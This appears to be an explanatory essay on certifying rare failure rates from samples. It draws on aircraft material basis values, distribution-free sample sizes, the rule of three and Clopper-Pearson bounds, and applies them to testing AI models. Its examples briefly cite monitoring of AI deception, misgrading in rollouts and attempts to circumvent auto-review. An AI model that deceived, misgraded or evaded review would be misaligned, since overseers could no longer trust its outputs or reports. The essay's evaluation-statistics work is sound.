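# Lower tolerance bounds and sample sizes for certifying rare AI failure rates

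## What it means to certify a rare failure rate from a sample

A lower tolerance bound is a number calculated from a sample such that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population exceeds it. Aircraft engineers use such bounds to certify materials. They break specimens of an alloy or composite and calculate a strength that nearly all of the unbroken material will exceed. The A-basis value, for instance, is a 95%-confidence lower bound on the 1st percentile of strength. People who test AI systems for safety have a similar problem. They run a system a number of times, see few or no failures, and want to estimate how often it will fail in use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces bounds from failure-free tests back to 1934. These methods are hard to apply to AI because even very rare failures can matter.

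In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in a million produces a particular failure, that is 2.5 billion × 0.000001 = 2,500 failures a day, or about one every 35 seconds. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation and gets "thousands of times per day". In a pre-release test of 10,000 runs, the expected number of failures is 0.01, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%.

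The message count is probably an underestimate by now. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025 and more than a billion by the end of August 2026.

### Populations, draws and failure rates

In statistics, a population is everything that a claim is about. For an alloy, it might be all the material that a mill will make to one specification. For a language model, somebody has to define the population by specifying the prompts, how often each one comes up, and the sampling settings. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The two temperatures define different populations,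 so finding no harmful responses at 0.7 is not evidence that there would be none at 1.0.

A draw is independent if its result carries no information about the result of any other draw. Specimens from a single panel are not independent draws from a mill's output, because they share that panel's defects. Similarly, a hundred paraphrases of one prompt are not independent draws from what users type. The 99% above assumes independence. The 2,500 is an average count, which is the same whether failures occur singly or in clusters, so it doesn't require independence, but it does assume that the one-in-a-million rate holds for the messages people really send.

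The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in a defined failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which the prompt, the sampling and the failure are all exactly defined. They ask Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to complete one line of Python that compares two secret tokens. The completion fails if a parser finds that it uses a plain equality test, because the running time of such a test can leak information about the secret. If failure instead meant a "harmful" completion, a judge would have to decide which completions fail. In Nazeri and colleagues' work, the judge may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The same model can have different failure rates under different judges.

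When a trial gives a measurement instead of a pass/fail result, we can also describe the population by its percentiles. The 1st percentile of strength, for example, is the value that 1% of the population falls below.

### One table, two questions

An engineer fixes the share of the population, say 99%, and asks what strength that share of the material exceeds, while a safety evaluator fixes the threshold for harm and asks what share of the population crosses it. Both questions can be answered from the same data. Here are ten invented specimens, weakest first.

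| Strength (MPa) | Share of the ten specimens that is stronger |
|---|---|
| 388 | 90% |
| 402 | 80% |
| 409 | 70% |
| 415 | 60% |
| 418 | 50% |
| 423 | 40% |
| 427 | 30% |
| 434 | 20% |
| 441 | 10% |
| 452 | 0% |

To find a strength that 90% of the specimens exceed, the engineer looks up 90% on the right and reads across to 388 MPa. If the evaluator counts anything below 410 MPa as a failure, he starts on the left, finds three specimens below that value, and reports a failure rate of 30%.

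Let F(t) be the share of the population with a strength below t. The evaluator starts with t and needs to find F(t), while the engineer starts with a value of F(t), say 0.01, and needs to find the corresponding t. "At least 99% of specimens reach 350 MPa" is the same claim as "the failure rate at a threshold of 350 MPa is at most 1%", so the arithmetic of aircraft certification also applies to AI.

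The engineer calculates a strength from the sample, and other specimens would have given a different value, but the evaluator must fix the threshold before seeing any results. With a threshold of 390 MPa, one specimen in the table fails. If the evaluator lowered the threshold to 385 MPa after seeing that failure, the sample would show no failures, but that result could not be used to certify a failure rate.

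Many AI evaluations are also based on a column of numbers like this one. Liu and colleagues define a rare event as a response whose score from a learned evaluator reaches a set threshold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that gives each response one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counts 0.75 or more as harmful. High scores are bad here, whereas high strengths are good, but the method is otherwise the same. Reducing the scores to pass or fail loses information about how close each one was to the threshold. With a threshold of 410 MPa, for example, specimens at 411 and 452 both simply pass. The advantage is that we don't need to assume anything about the shape of the distribution of strengths or scores, because the number of failures is binomial whatever that shape is, as long as the draws are independent.

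### What the 95% refers to

A certificate has to apply to the material as a whole, but the table covers only ten specimens. The next ten might include one at 370 MPa. Any claim about the population therefore carries some risk that the sample was lucky, and statisticians limit that risk by setting a confidence level.

A 95% confidence level means that if many testers each drew a fresh sample from the same population and computed an upper bound U on the failure rate p by the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a U no smaller than p. This is written P(p ≤ U) ≥ 0.95, where U varies from sample to sample and p is a fixed but unknown number.

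So the 95% describes the method, not the probability that the particular bound on the certificate is right. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the second reading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and illustrate it with an example. Take two independent observations from a continuous population whose mean is unknown. If the first is larger, give an interval containing all the real numbers; otherwise give an empty interval. This procedure is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But anyone who has seen the two observations knows for certain whether the resulting interval contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals, recognized this from the start. Morey and colleagues quote him as writing that the answer to whether a computed interval has the stated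 probability of containing the true value "is obviously in the negative".

Suppose a firm builds a thousand systems, each of which fails slightly more often than once in 100 trials, and certifies as "below 1%" any system that gets through 299 trials without a failure. About 50 systems will pass by luck, and all of their certificates will be false. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because in the other 950 or so tests at least one failure will raise the bound above 1%, where the true rate is. The 95% describes all thousand tests, but a customer sees only the systems that passed.

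To calculate how likely a given certificate is to be right, one would have to know or assume what share of the systems tested were good. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that an interval with a 95% probability of containing the truth requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values were before the data came in. Such an interval is called a Bayesian credible interval, and beginners are not the only people who confuse it with a confidence interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds misreadings of confidence intervals in every group that researchers have studied, including highly educated people with long experience.

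Confidence is still useful. Neyman meant it to control how often a person who follows the rule will be wrong in the long run, which a regulator could reasonably want. But the long run has to include the tests that went badly.

A second confusion is between the two percentages in a certificate, as in "99% of specimens, with 95% confidence", which measure different things. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure rates of control policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), uses the confidence level to handle statistical uncertainty and the largest acceptable failure rate to express how much risk the deployer will tolerate. Running more trials can raise the confidence level, but the deployer still has to decide whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable.

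### Estimates, bounds and forecasts

A point estimate is a single best guess at the failure rate. With direct sampling, which means running the system on its own distribution and counting failures, the estimate is failures divided by trials. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the system card of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, where a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts, or about 170 responses. If the prompts were independent draws, 170 flags are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15% either way, at least as a measure of how often the monitor raises a flag.

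When a sample contains no failures, the same division gives zero. Reichherzer and colleagues also cite a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts (complete runs) of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, and the system card of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, which reports a 0.0% share of samples and no attempt to circumvent auto-review. They say of such results that "zero is not a rate", and they are right, because a model that misgraded once in every 10,000 rollouts would have about a three in four chance of producing no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts.

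A test with no failures supports an upper confidence bound, a statement that the failure rate is no higher than some value. In the earlier example, a service handles 2.5 billion messages a day and had no failures in 10,000 test runs. The point estimate is zero failures a day. The standard calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, or about 750,000 failures a day. The example assumes the true number is 2,500, so the point estimate is wrong, and the bound is correct but too loose to plan around.

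Bounds are also poor at comparing systems. In the Python test, 2,000 rollouts typically produce no failures from either the original model or the version with extra security training. Both then get the same bound, so the developer cannot tell whether the training helped. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand rollouts in total to show by direct sampling that it did.

This is why researchers have developed cleverer methods, which try to estimate a tiny rate without waiting for failures to occur on their own. Nazeri and colleagues object that such methods, including Angell and colleagues', deliver "only empirical estimates without theoretical guarantees". That is too strong, because Angell and colleagues' estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, and it converges on the true rate as the samples grow. Liu and colleagues prove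 that theirs is unbiased for any finite number of samples. But an unbiased estimate from a single run can be far too low, and we can't tell how often that happens just from knowing that the estimator is unbiased. The objection is therefore valid against using these estimates as certificates.

The main result of Nazeri and colleagues is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, which they get by adding up the probabilities of the particular harmful responses their search has found. If the judge is right about those responses, the bound is certain and needs no confidence level. It can prove that a model's probability of responding harmfully to a given prompt is at least a certain value, but not that the model is safe, which would require an upper bound.

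A forecast is a claim about trials that have not happened yet, such as tomorrow's messages. Angell and colleagues make one when they use measurements on a set of test queries to predict the average and the worst harm on queries outside the set. A forecast is subject to any error in the rate, depends on future trials resembling past ones, and must also allow for chance. Even if the one-in-a-million rate were known exactly and messages were independent, the daily number of failures would vary between about 2,400 and 2,600 on most days.

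At smaller volumes, chance matters more. Angell and colleagues illustrate the danger of rare failures with a system that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each. They correctly say that the expected number of failures is one a day, but their formula treats this number as the probability of at least one failure. That approximation works only when the expected number is well below one. If the queries are independent, the true probability is about 63%, so the system would have no failures on more than a third of days.

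## What A-basis and B-basis values claim about a material

An A-basis value is a 95%-confidence lower bound on the 1st percentile of a material's strength (or of another property, such as stiffness). Engineers also use a less strict B-basis value, which bounds the 10th percentile with the same confidence. If A is the A-basis value that a procedure gives for a random sample and x is the true 1st percentile, the procedure must satisfy P(A ≤ x) ≥ 0.95. Whenever A ≤ x, at least 99% of the material is at least as strong as A, so a bound on the 1st percentile is also a lower tolerance bound for 99% of the material. *Assessing the Robustness of Uncertainty Determination for In-Plane Property Datasets* (Edser, 2026) quotes both forms of the definition from CMH-17, the handbook that aircraft engineers use for composite materials.

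### Sixty carbon-fibre specimens

The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP), at Wichita State University, publishes basis values for aircraft composites. In one of its reports, *Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg at 192 gsm*, Chavez-Salas and Castillo (2025) analysed a material made of parallel carbon fibres in resin. One set of tests measured the stress at which specimens broke when pulled along the fibres at 70°F. The tests used 60 specimens from five batches, and the handbook requires at least 55 specimens and five batches for an A-basis value. The mean strength, adjusted to a standard thickness, was 547.7 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch), or about 3,780 MPa. The standard deviation was 21.63 ksi, or 3.95% of the mean, a ratio called the coefficient of variation.

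| Quantity | Strength (ksi) |
|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 542.1 to 553.3 |
| Estimated 10th percentile | 520.0 |
| Weakest of the 60 specimens | 499.2 |
| Estimated 1st percentile | 497.4 |
| B-basis value, recommended | 497.4 |
| B-basis value, from the measured spread | 491.8 |
| A-basis value, recommended | 461.0 |
| A-basis value, from the measured spread | 452.5 |

The basis values and the weakest specimen come from the NCAMP report. The other three rows follow from the report's mean and standard deviation if we treat the specimens as independent draws from a normal distribution.

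We estimate the 1st percentile by subtracting 2.326 standard deviations from the mean, which gives 497.4 ksi. (The recommended B-basis value happens to be the same number.) Such an estimate is too high in about half of all samples, and a designer who used it would then be relying on a strength that more than 1% of the material doesn't reach. The A-basis values are 36 to 45 ksi lower because the procedure used to calculate them should give too high a value in at most 5% of samples.

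The confidence interval for the mean only estimates the average strength. About half of the material is weaker than the mean, however precisely we know it. With 6,000 specimens, the interval would shrink to about a tenth of its present width, while the A-basis value would rise and level off near the true 1st percentile.

A B-basis value should be read as a strength that at most a tenth of the material falls below, and the true share may be far smaller. All 60 specimens were stronger than 497.4 ksi. If exactly a tenth of the material were weaker than that, 60 independent specimens would all exceed it with probability 0.9^60, or about 0.2%.

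Edser compares the B-basis value with the range in which a further specimen should fall with 95% confidence. For 18 specimens of a different composite, the bottom of that range was 512.6 MPa and the B-basis value, assuming a normal distribution, was 515.9 MPa. Edser takes this close agreement as support for both methods, but I think any 18 specimens would show it, because the two results lie 2.11 and 1.974 standard deviations below the mean, and those factors depend only on the sample size. In a very large sample the factors would be 1.96 and 1.28, and the results would be about 16 MPa apart.

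### Where judgement enters the number

The table has two versions of each basis value because Chavez-Salas and Castillo don't fully trust the measured spread. Manufacturers usually make the material for a qualification programme within two or three weeks, sometimes from shared raw ingredients, so it varies less than material made over years of production will. CMH-17 therefore raises a low coefficient of variation before the calculation. A coefficient below 4% becomes 6%, one between 4% and 8% becomes half its value plus 4 percentage points, and a higher one stays the same. The 3.95% measured here became 6%. NCAMP intends the adjustment to be temporary, until the manufacturer has made and tested roughly 8 to 15 production batches.

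In this case the recommended basis values are higher than the unadjusted ones, although the adjustment is supposed to lower them. In the original data, the five batches differed so much that the analysts had to use a method that allows for differences between batches, which gave low values. After the adjustment, the batches counted as similar enough to pool with results from other temperatures, and pooling gave higher values. So the recommended value isn't always the more cautious one, and its 95% confidence depends partly on a 6% figure that nobody measured in these specimens.

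A basis value also applies only to a particular material in particular conditions. Chavez-Salas and Castillo tell aircraft companies to assume that the data do not apply to material bought without NCAMP's specification, which controls the fibre, the resin and the manufacturing process. Wet specimens at 250°F had a mean strength of 489.7 ksi, 11% lower than at 70°F, but the A-basis value calculated from the measured spread was 38% lower, at 278.6 ksi.

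### Handbooks, specification minimums and S-basis values

US aircraft designers traditionally took their values for metals from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-5. According to the FAA guidance *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), a new handbook, MMPDS, replaced it on 31 January 2003 with technically equivalent contents. SAE's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2025) notes that the US Air Force cancelled the last edition of the old handbook in March 2006. The composites handbook, CMH-17, was also once a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-17.

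Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), a summary by the research organisation that analyses the metals handbook's data, uses T99 for the 95%-confidence lower bound on the 1st percentile and T90 for the bound on the 10th. In the handbook, the B-basis value is T90, but the A-basis value is the lower of T99 and the specification minimum.

A specification minimum is the lowest strength a buyer has agreed to accept, and it need not correspond to any percentile. Suppose T99 is 70 ksi and the specification minimum is 66 ksi. If a mill's process got worse, the mill could still sell metal at 67 ksi, so the designer should not count on 70. The A-basis value is therefore 66 ksi, which is still a valid lower tolerance bound because it is below T99.

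Older handbooks printed specification minimums as S-basis values, without a stated probability or confidence. In Battelle's current definition, an S-basis value is a T99 that does not meet the A-basis requirements for sample size or for how well a distribution fits the data. A presentation by MMPDS (2015) gave 100 specimens as the minimum sample for an A-basis value from a fitted distribution, so a T99 from 40 specimens could only be an S-basis value. Battelle's *Minutes of the 44th MMPDS Coordination Meeting* (2024) record that the handbook's committee sent out a new definition of S-basis for approval and opened a separate item to define "specification minimum". Someone who finds an S-basis value in an old design therefore has to check which edition it came from. The FAA's guidance accepts published A and B values but requires case-by-case approval for S values.

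### The airworthiness rule and redundant structure

The US federal regulation 14 CFR 25.613 governs material strength values for airliners and other large aeroplanes. Until July 1990, it required manufacturers to use the military handbooks' A or B values unless the FAA had approved others. The FAA then replaced the named handbooks with levels of probability and confidence, without specifying a statistical method, as its *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) explains.

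The current eCFR text, *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" where the load passes through a single member whose failure would cause the component to lose structural integrity. For redundant structures, where other members would safely carry the load if one failed, it requires 90 percent probability with 95 percent confidence. These are the levels of A-basis and B-basis values, respectively, although the regulation uses neither name.

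The 90% requirement is weaker, so it allows a higher design strength. For the Toray composite, a designer could use 497.4 ksi instead of 461.0 ksi, about 8% more, and make the part lighter.

Redundancy justifies using a B-basis value because one weak member is no longer enough to bring down the structure. If a load hangs from a single rod and the designer uses a correct A-basis value, the chance that the rod is weaker than that value is at most 1%. If the load hangs from two rods, each able to carry all of it, and the designer uses a correct B-basis value, each rod has up to a 10% chance of being weaker than that value. But if the rods' strengths are independent, the chance that both are weaker is at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The regulation doesn't derive its percentages this way, and real structures are more complicated, but the example shows how a 90% value can give the same protection as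 a 99% value.

If both rods came from the same bad batch, the chance that both are weak could be close to 10%. And if neither rod could carry the whole load alone, the second would add little protection.

### Why one weak specimen in a hundred is tolerable

An A-basis value allows up to one specimen in a hundred to be weaker than that value. A failure rate that high would be intolerable for an aircraft part, but a part breaks only when the load on it exceeds its strength, so one weaker than the design value won't necessarily break. Kloppenborg (2020) points out in *cmstatr*, a paper on software for calculating basis values, that designers have to make sure the design values exceed the stresses the material will meet in service.

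In an invented example, the strength of a part, R, is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The highest load on the part during its life, L, is independent of R and normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 6. The true 1st percentile of strength is 100 − 2.326 × 5 = 88.4, so one part in a hundred is weaker than 88.4.

The part fails if R − L is below zero. This difference is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 − 50 = 50 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 6²) = 7.81. Zero is therefore 50/7.81 = 6.40 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of failure is about 8 in 10^11, or roughly one in 13 billion. Even among the weakest 1% of parts, only about one in 130 million would fail.

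The probability of failure is this small because the typical strength is twice the typical load. Raising the mean load from 50 to 60 increases it about 2,000 times, to about 1.5 in 10 million, although the material and its A-basis value haven't changed. Testing more specimens, which engineers call coupons, wouldn't change the probability of failure, because it doesn't make any part stronger. It would tell the designer more about the material, and a typical A-basis value in this example would rise from about 86 with 60 coupons to just under 88 with 600.

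The small number also depends on the assumption that both distributions are normal far out in their tails. A part that fails in this example typically has a strength of around 79, more than four standard deviations below the mean. Only about one part in 75,000 is that weak, so a test of 60 coupons would almost certainly include none that weak.

Suppose that one part in a thousand has a hidden flaw, and that flawed parts have a mean strength of 70 instead of 100, with the same standard deviation. The true 1st percentile falls only from 88.4 to 88.2, and a sample of 60 coupons would contain no flawed ones about 94% of the time. Yet the probability of failure rises to about 5 in a million, nearly 70,000 times what it was. An A-basis value of 86 would be correct for both materials, so a designer could not use it to tell them apart.

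Coupons are also much simpler than the structures made from the same material. A basis value allows for variation between coupons, but not for errors in predicting the strength of a structure such as a wing from them. Fong, Heckert and Filliben (2012), in *Composites Failure Criteria, Uncertainty Propagation, and Estimation of the A-Basis and B-Basis*, cite a 2002 review that compared experiments with 14 theories of how layered composites fail. It concluded that in most cases a designer could hope, at best, to predict the final failure of a laminate with fibres in several directions to within ±50%. Theories may have improved since. In the example, a structure 50% weaker than predicted would have a mean strength equal to the mean load, and would fail half the time.

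### Does a language model have a margin?

A pass/fail test of a language model usually has no equivalent of the gap between load and strength. If failure means that the model gives a user dangerous instructions, a failed trial is already the event the developer wants to prevent, and it can do harm without coinciding with an unusually high load. A certificate of "99% with 95% confidence" can be good enough for a wing part, but for a service with 2.5 billion messages a day it would still allow 25 million failures a day.

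A developer could try to create a margin by making the test stricter than the real requirement. Angell and colleagues' judge counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. An evaluator could instead fail every score of 0.5 or more, so that the rate of serious harm would be lower than the measured failure rate. How much lower depends on how the scores above 0.5 are distributed. A model that usually either refuses or complies in full would have few scores in the middle, so the stricter threshold would add almost no margin. To get from a measured 1% to a claim like one in a billion, the evaluator would have to assume the shape of the distribution's tail, as in the aircraft example, but with much less reason to trust the assumption.

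Another approach is to test with harder prompts than users normally send. Engineers can do this with loads because a rod that holds 90 units will also hold 50, provided the heavier load hasn't damaged it. Prompts have no such order, so a model may refuse an elaborate attempt to trick it and still answer a plainly worded request that its training missed. Passing a hard test is encouraging, but it doesn't bound the failure rate for ordinary messages.

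Redundancy seems more promising to me. A developer can add a second system to check each response before the user sees it, so that harm requires both to fail. If the model fails once in 1,000 messages and the checker misses one failure in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, provided that the checker is no worse on the failures the model produces. That condition is hard to meet because a checker built from the same model may have the same blind spots, just as two rods from one batch may have the same defect. The evaluator can test the model and checker together, counting only the harmful responses that get through, and so avoid assuming that their failures are independent. But this is again a pass/fail test with no safety margin, so the trials themselves have to show that the failure rate is as low as the developer needs.

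## Sample sizes that assume no distribution: 29, 299 and the rule of three

We can calculate how many trials it takes to support a claim without knowing the shape of the population's distribution. Strength is the easiest example to follow. If the sample is large enough, the lower tolerance bound is the strength of the weakest specimen.

### The weakest of 29 specimens

Suppose an engineer breaks n specimens and reports the lowest strength as a B-basis value. This bound is correct if at least one specimen comes from the weakest tenth of the material, because the lowest strength is then no higher than the unknown 10th percentile. The bound is too high only if all n specimens come from the stronger nine-tenths.

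Each specimen has a 0.9 chance of coming from the strong part, so n independent specimens all come from it with probability 0.9^n. A B-basis value may be too high in at most 5% of samples, so we need 0.9^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.43, which rounds up to 29 specimens. With 28 specimens the chance of error is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%.

An A-basis value concerns the weakest 1% of the material, so the condition becomes 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. This requires n ≥ 298.07, so at least 299 specimens are needed. More generally, the lowest of n strengths is a 95%-confidence lower bound on the p-th quantile if (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

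This argument uses only the fact that a tenth of the material is weaker than the 10th percentile, which is true of any continuous distribution, so the bound is distribution-free. The statistician Samuel Wilks derived the general method in *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941). It also works when several specimens can have exactly the same strength, as long as the claim is that the material is "at least as strong as" the bound. But the specimens have to be independent draws from the material the claim is about.

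The old military handbook for composites, *MIL-HDBK-17-1F Volume 1, Chapter 8 Statistical Methods*, allows this method for B-basis values from more than 28 specimens and for A-basis values from more than 298. It reserves the method for data that Weibull, normal and lognormal distributions all fit badly. For smaller samples, it gives the Hanson-Koopmans method, which makes a mild assumption about the distribution's shape.

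Few composite programmes break 299 specimens to measure one property. Edser lists the current handbook's minimum sample sizes as 75 specimens for an A-basis value and 55 for a B-basis value, or 55 and 18 under a reduced scheme. The weakest of the 60 Toray composite specimens broke at 499.2 ksi. If the specimens were independent draws, that strength is a lower bound on the 1st percentile with only 1 − 0.99^60 = 45% confidence. Calculating an A-basis value from 60 specimens therefore requires assuming a distribution.

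### What extra specimens buy

The lowest measured strength is usually a very cautious bound. On average, 1/(n + 1) of the material is weaker than the weakest of n specimens. With 29 specimens that is 3.3%, although a B-basis value may have up to 10% of the material below it. Designing to the lower strength makes the part heavier than it needs to be.

With a larger sample, the engineer can report the second-lowest strength instead. This value is too high if at most one specimen comes from the weak tenth, which has a probability of

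0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1).

The first term is the chance that no specimen comes from the weak tenth. The second is the chance that exactly one does, with a factor of n because any of the n specimens could be that one. The sum first drops below 5% at n = 46. For an A-basis value, the same calculation with 0.99 and 0.01 gives n = 473.

The rth-lowest strength is too high if fewer than r specimens come from the weak part, so the probability of this is a sum of r terms. In *cmstatr Validation*, Kloppenborg reproduces the current handbook's list of the resulting sample sizes and checks them against his software. The average shares in the table below are r/(n + 1).

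| Strength reported | Specimens for B-basis | Average share of material weaker | Specimens for A-basis | Average share of material weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 29 | 3.3% | 299 | 0.33% |
| Second-lowest | 46 | 4.3% | 473 | 0.42% |
| Third-lowest | 61 | 4.8% | 628 | 0.48% |
| Fourth-lowest | 76 | 5.2% | 773 | 0.52% |
| Fifth-lowest | 89 | 5.6% | 913 | 0.55% |

More specimens therefore allow a higher design strength at the same confidence, but the gains get smaller. Even with 203 specimens, when the engineer can report the 14th-lowest strength as the B-basis value, an average of 6.9% of the material is weaker than that value.

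One of Kloppenborg's test data sets, which has 61 values, shows how the bound rises as the sample grows. An engineer who had only the first 29 values would report the lowest, 117.2. With the first 46, the engineer would report the second-lowest, 121.1, and with all 61, the third-lowest, 122.7. The last value, 137.8, is close to the middle of the data, but adding it raises the B-basis value from 121.1 to 122.7 because using the third-lowest value requires a sample of 61.

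The higher-ranked values are also less sensitive to a single odd specimen. If a technician damages one specimen while mounting it, the lowest strength in the sample might drop sharply, but the third-lowest will usually change little.

An engineer may also want assurance that the bound is not needlessly low. Kirkpatrick published tables for choosing a sample size so that, with a stated probability, the share of the population within the limit is within d of p. This limits the risk of setting the bound so high that too much of the material falls below it, or so low that it leaves usable strength out of the design.

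### The rule of three

An evaluator who runs n independent trials without a failure can use the same equation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 299, that chance is just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher rate. So 299 failure-free trials support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, just as 299 specimens support an A-basis value. In both cases, the risk is that the sample contains none of the worst 1% of the population.

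Evaluators often have a fixed number of clean trials and want to know what rate they can rule out. The upper bound U is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When U is small, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, so nU ≈ 2.996, which gives the rule of three, U ≈ 3/n.

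Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a death can only rule out death rates above about 6%.

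The rule of three is slightly conservative because its upper bound is a little higher than the exact one. With 30 trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. A medical paper, *The First Positive*, applies the rule to a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000 results. The rule gives 3/13,000, and the exact bound is 2.9954/13,000.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
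|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. An evaluator who can run only 5,000 trials therefore can't usefully claim a limit of one in a million by accepting lower confidence. After 5,000 trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below one in a million is 1 − 0.999999^5,000, or 0.5%.

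Whether three million trials is a lot depends on what counts as a trial. In July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving that many messages in less than two minutes. If each trial is an hour-long task for an AI agent, three million take about 340 years of running time, although many can run at once.

By the rule of three, a developer needs about three days' worth of traffic without a failure to show that a service has fewer than one failure a day on average, whatever its traffic volume. For a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 7.5 billion trials without a failure.

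### When some trials fail

A failure does not make the test useless. Clopper and Pearson published a general method in 1934 that gives an upper bound for any number of failures. If k of n trials fail, the bound U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. When k = 0, the only term left is (1 − U)^n, which gives the bound for a test with no failures. One failure in 299 trials gives a bound of about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for none.

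The sum has the same form as the one for the rth-lowest strength, with k = r − 1. So 473 trials with at most one failure support a limit of 1%, just as the second-lowest of 473 strengths is an A-basis value. When the bound is small, it is approximately a constant divided by n, where the constant depends only on the number of failures and is about 3.00 for none, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three.

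The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact in the sense that its confidence never falls below 95% when the trials are independent and n is fixed in advance. Its confidence is often higher because failures come in whole numbers. For example, if the true rate is 0.5%, a test with 299 trials always gives a correct bound, because even the lowest possible bound, from no failures, is 1.0%.

### Good systems that fail the test

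The confidence level limits how often a bad system passes, but a developer also cares how often a good system fails. Suppose the limit is 1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.1%. The chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is 0.999^299, or 74%, so about one in four such systems would fail the test even though they meet the limit.

A system with a true failure rate of half the limit would pass a zero-failure test 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a rate of about 1/58 of the limit. A developer who plans such a test for a limit of one in a million should therefore expect the system to fail unless its true rate is much lower.

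The developer can reduce this risk by allowing some failures and running more trials, as long as it sets both numbers before the test begins.

| Failures allowed | Trials for a limit of 1% | Trials for a limit of one in a million | Chance that a system at a tenth of the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.00 million | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4.74 million | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6.30 million | 97% |
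| 3 | 773 | 7.75 million | 99% |

A system whose failure rate is at the limit passes each of the four tests about 5% of the time. Allowing three failures instead of none takes 2.6 times as many trials and almost eliminates the risk of rejecting a system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. It helps less for a system at half the limit, which still passes only 46% of the time.

The zero-failure test is popular because it needs the fewest trials, but it saves less than it appears to. A good system can still fail the test, and the usual responses (running more trials, or patching the system and testing again) can lower the confidence level.

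### Why a bound makes a poor estimate

Three million failure-free trials can show that a failure rate is below one in a million, but they cannot estimate the rate itself. The relative standard error of a direct-sampling estimate, which is the typical size of its error as a share of the true rate, is √((1 − p)/(np)). When p is small, this is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a rate of one in a million, that requires about 100 million trials, 33 times as many as the zero-failure test.

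*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives two reasons not to use the rule-of-three bound as an estimate. One is that comparisons can become incoherent when people mix methods. Suppose an old system failed once in 1,000 trials and a new one never failed in 1,000. An analyst who divides failures by trials for the old system but uses the rule of three for the new one gets 0.1% and 0.3%. The new system then looks three times worse, even though it did better in the same test.

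The other reason is that combining bounds compounds their pessimism. If a product has ten modules and each has passed 1,000 separate trials without a failure, the bound for each module is 0.3%, and adding the bounds gives 3% for the product. But if the ten failure rates added up to more than 0.3%, all ten modules would pass without a failure in fewer than 5% of such tests. The data therefore support a bound of 0.3% on the total, a tenth of the sum of the separate bounds.

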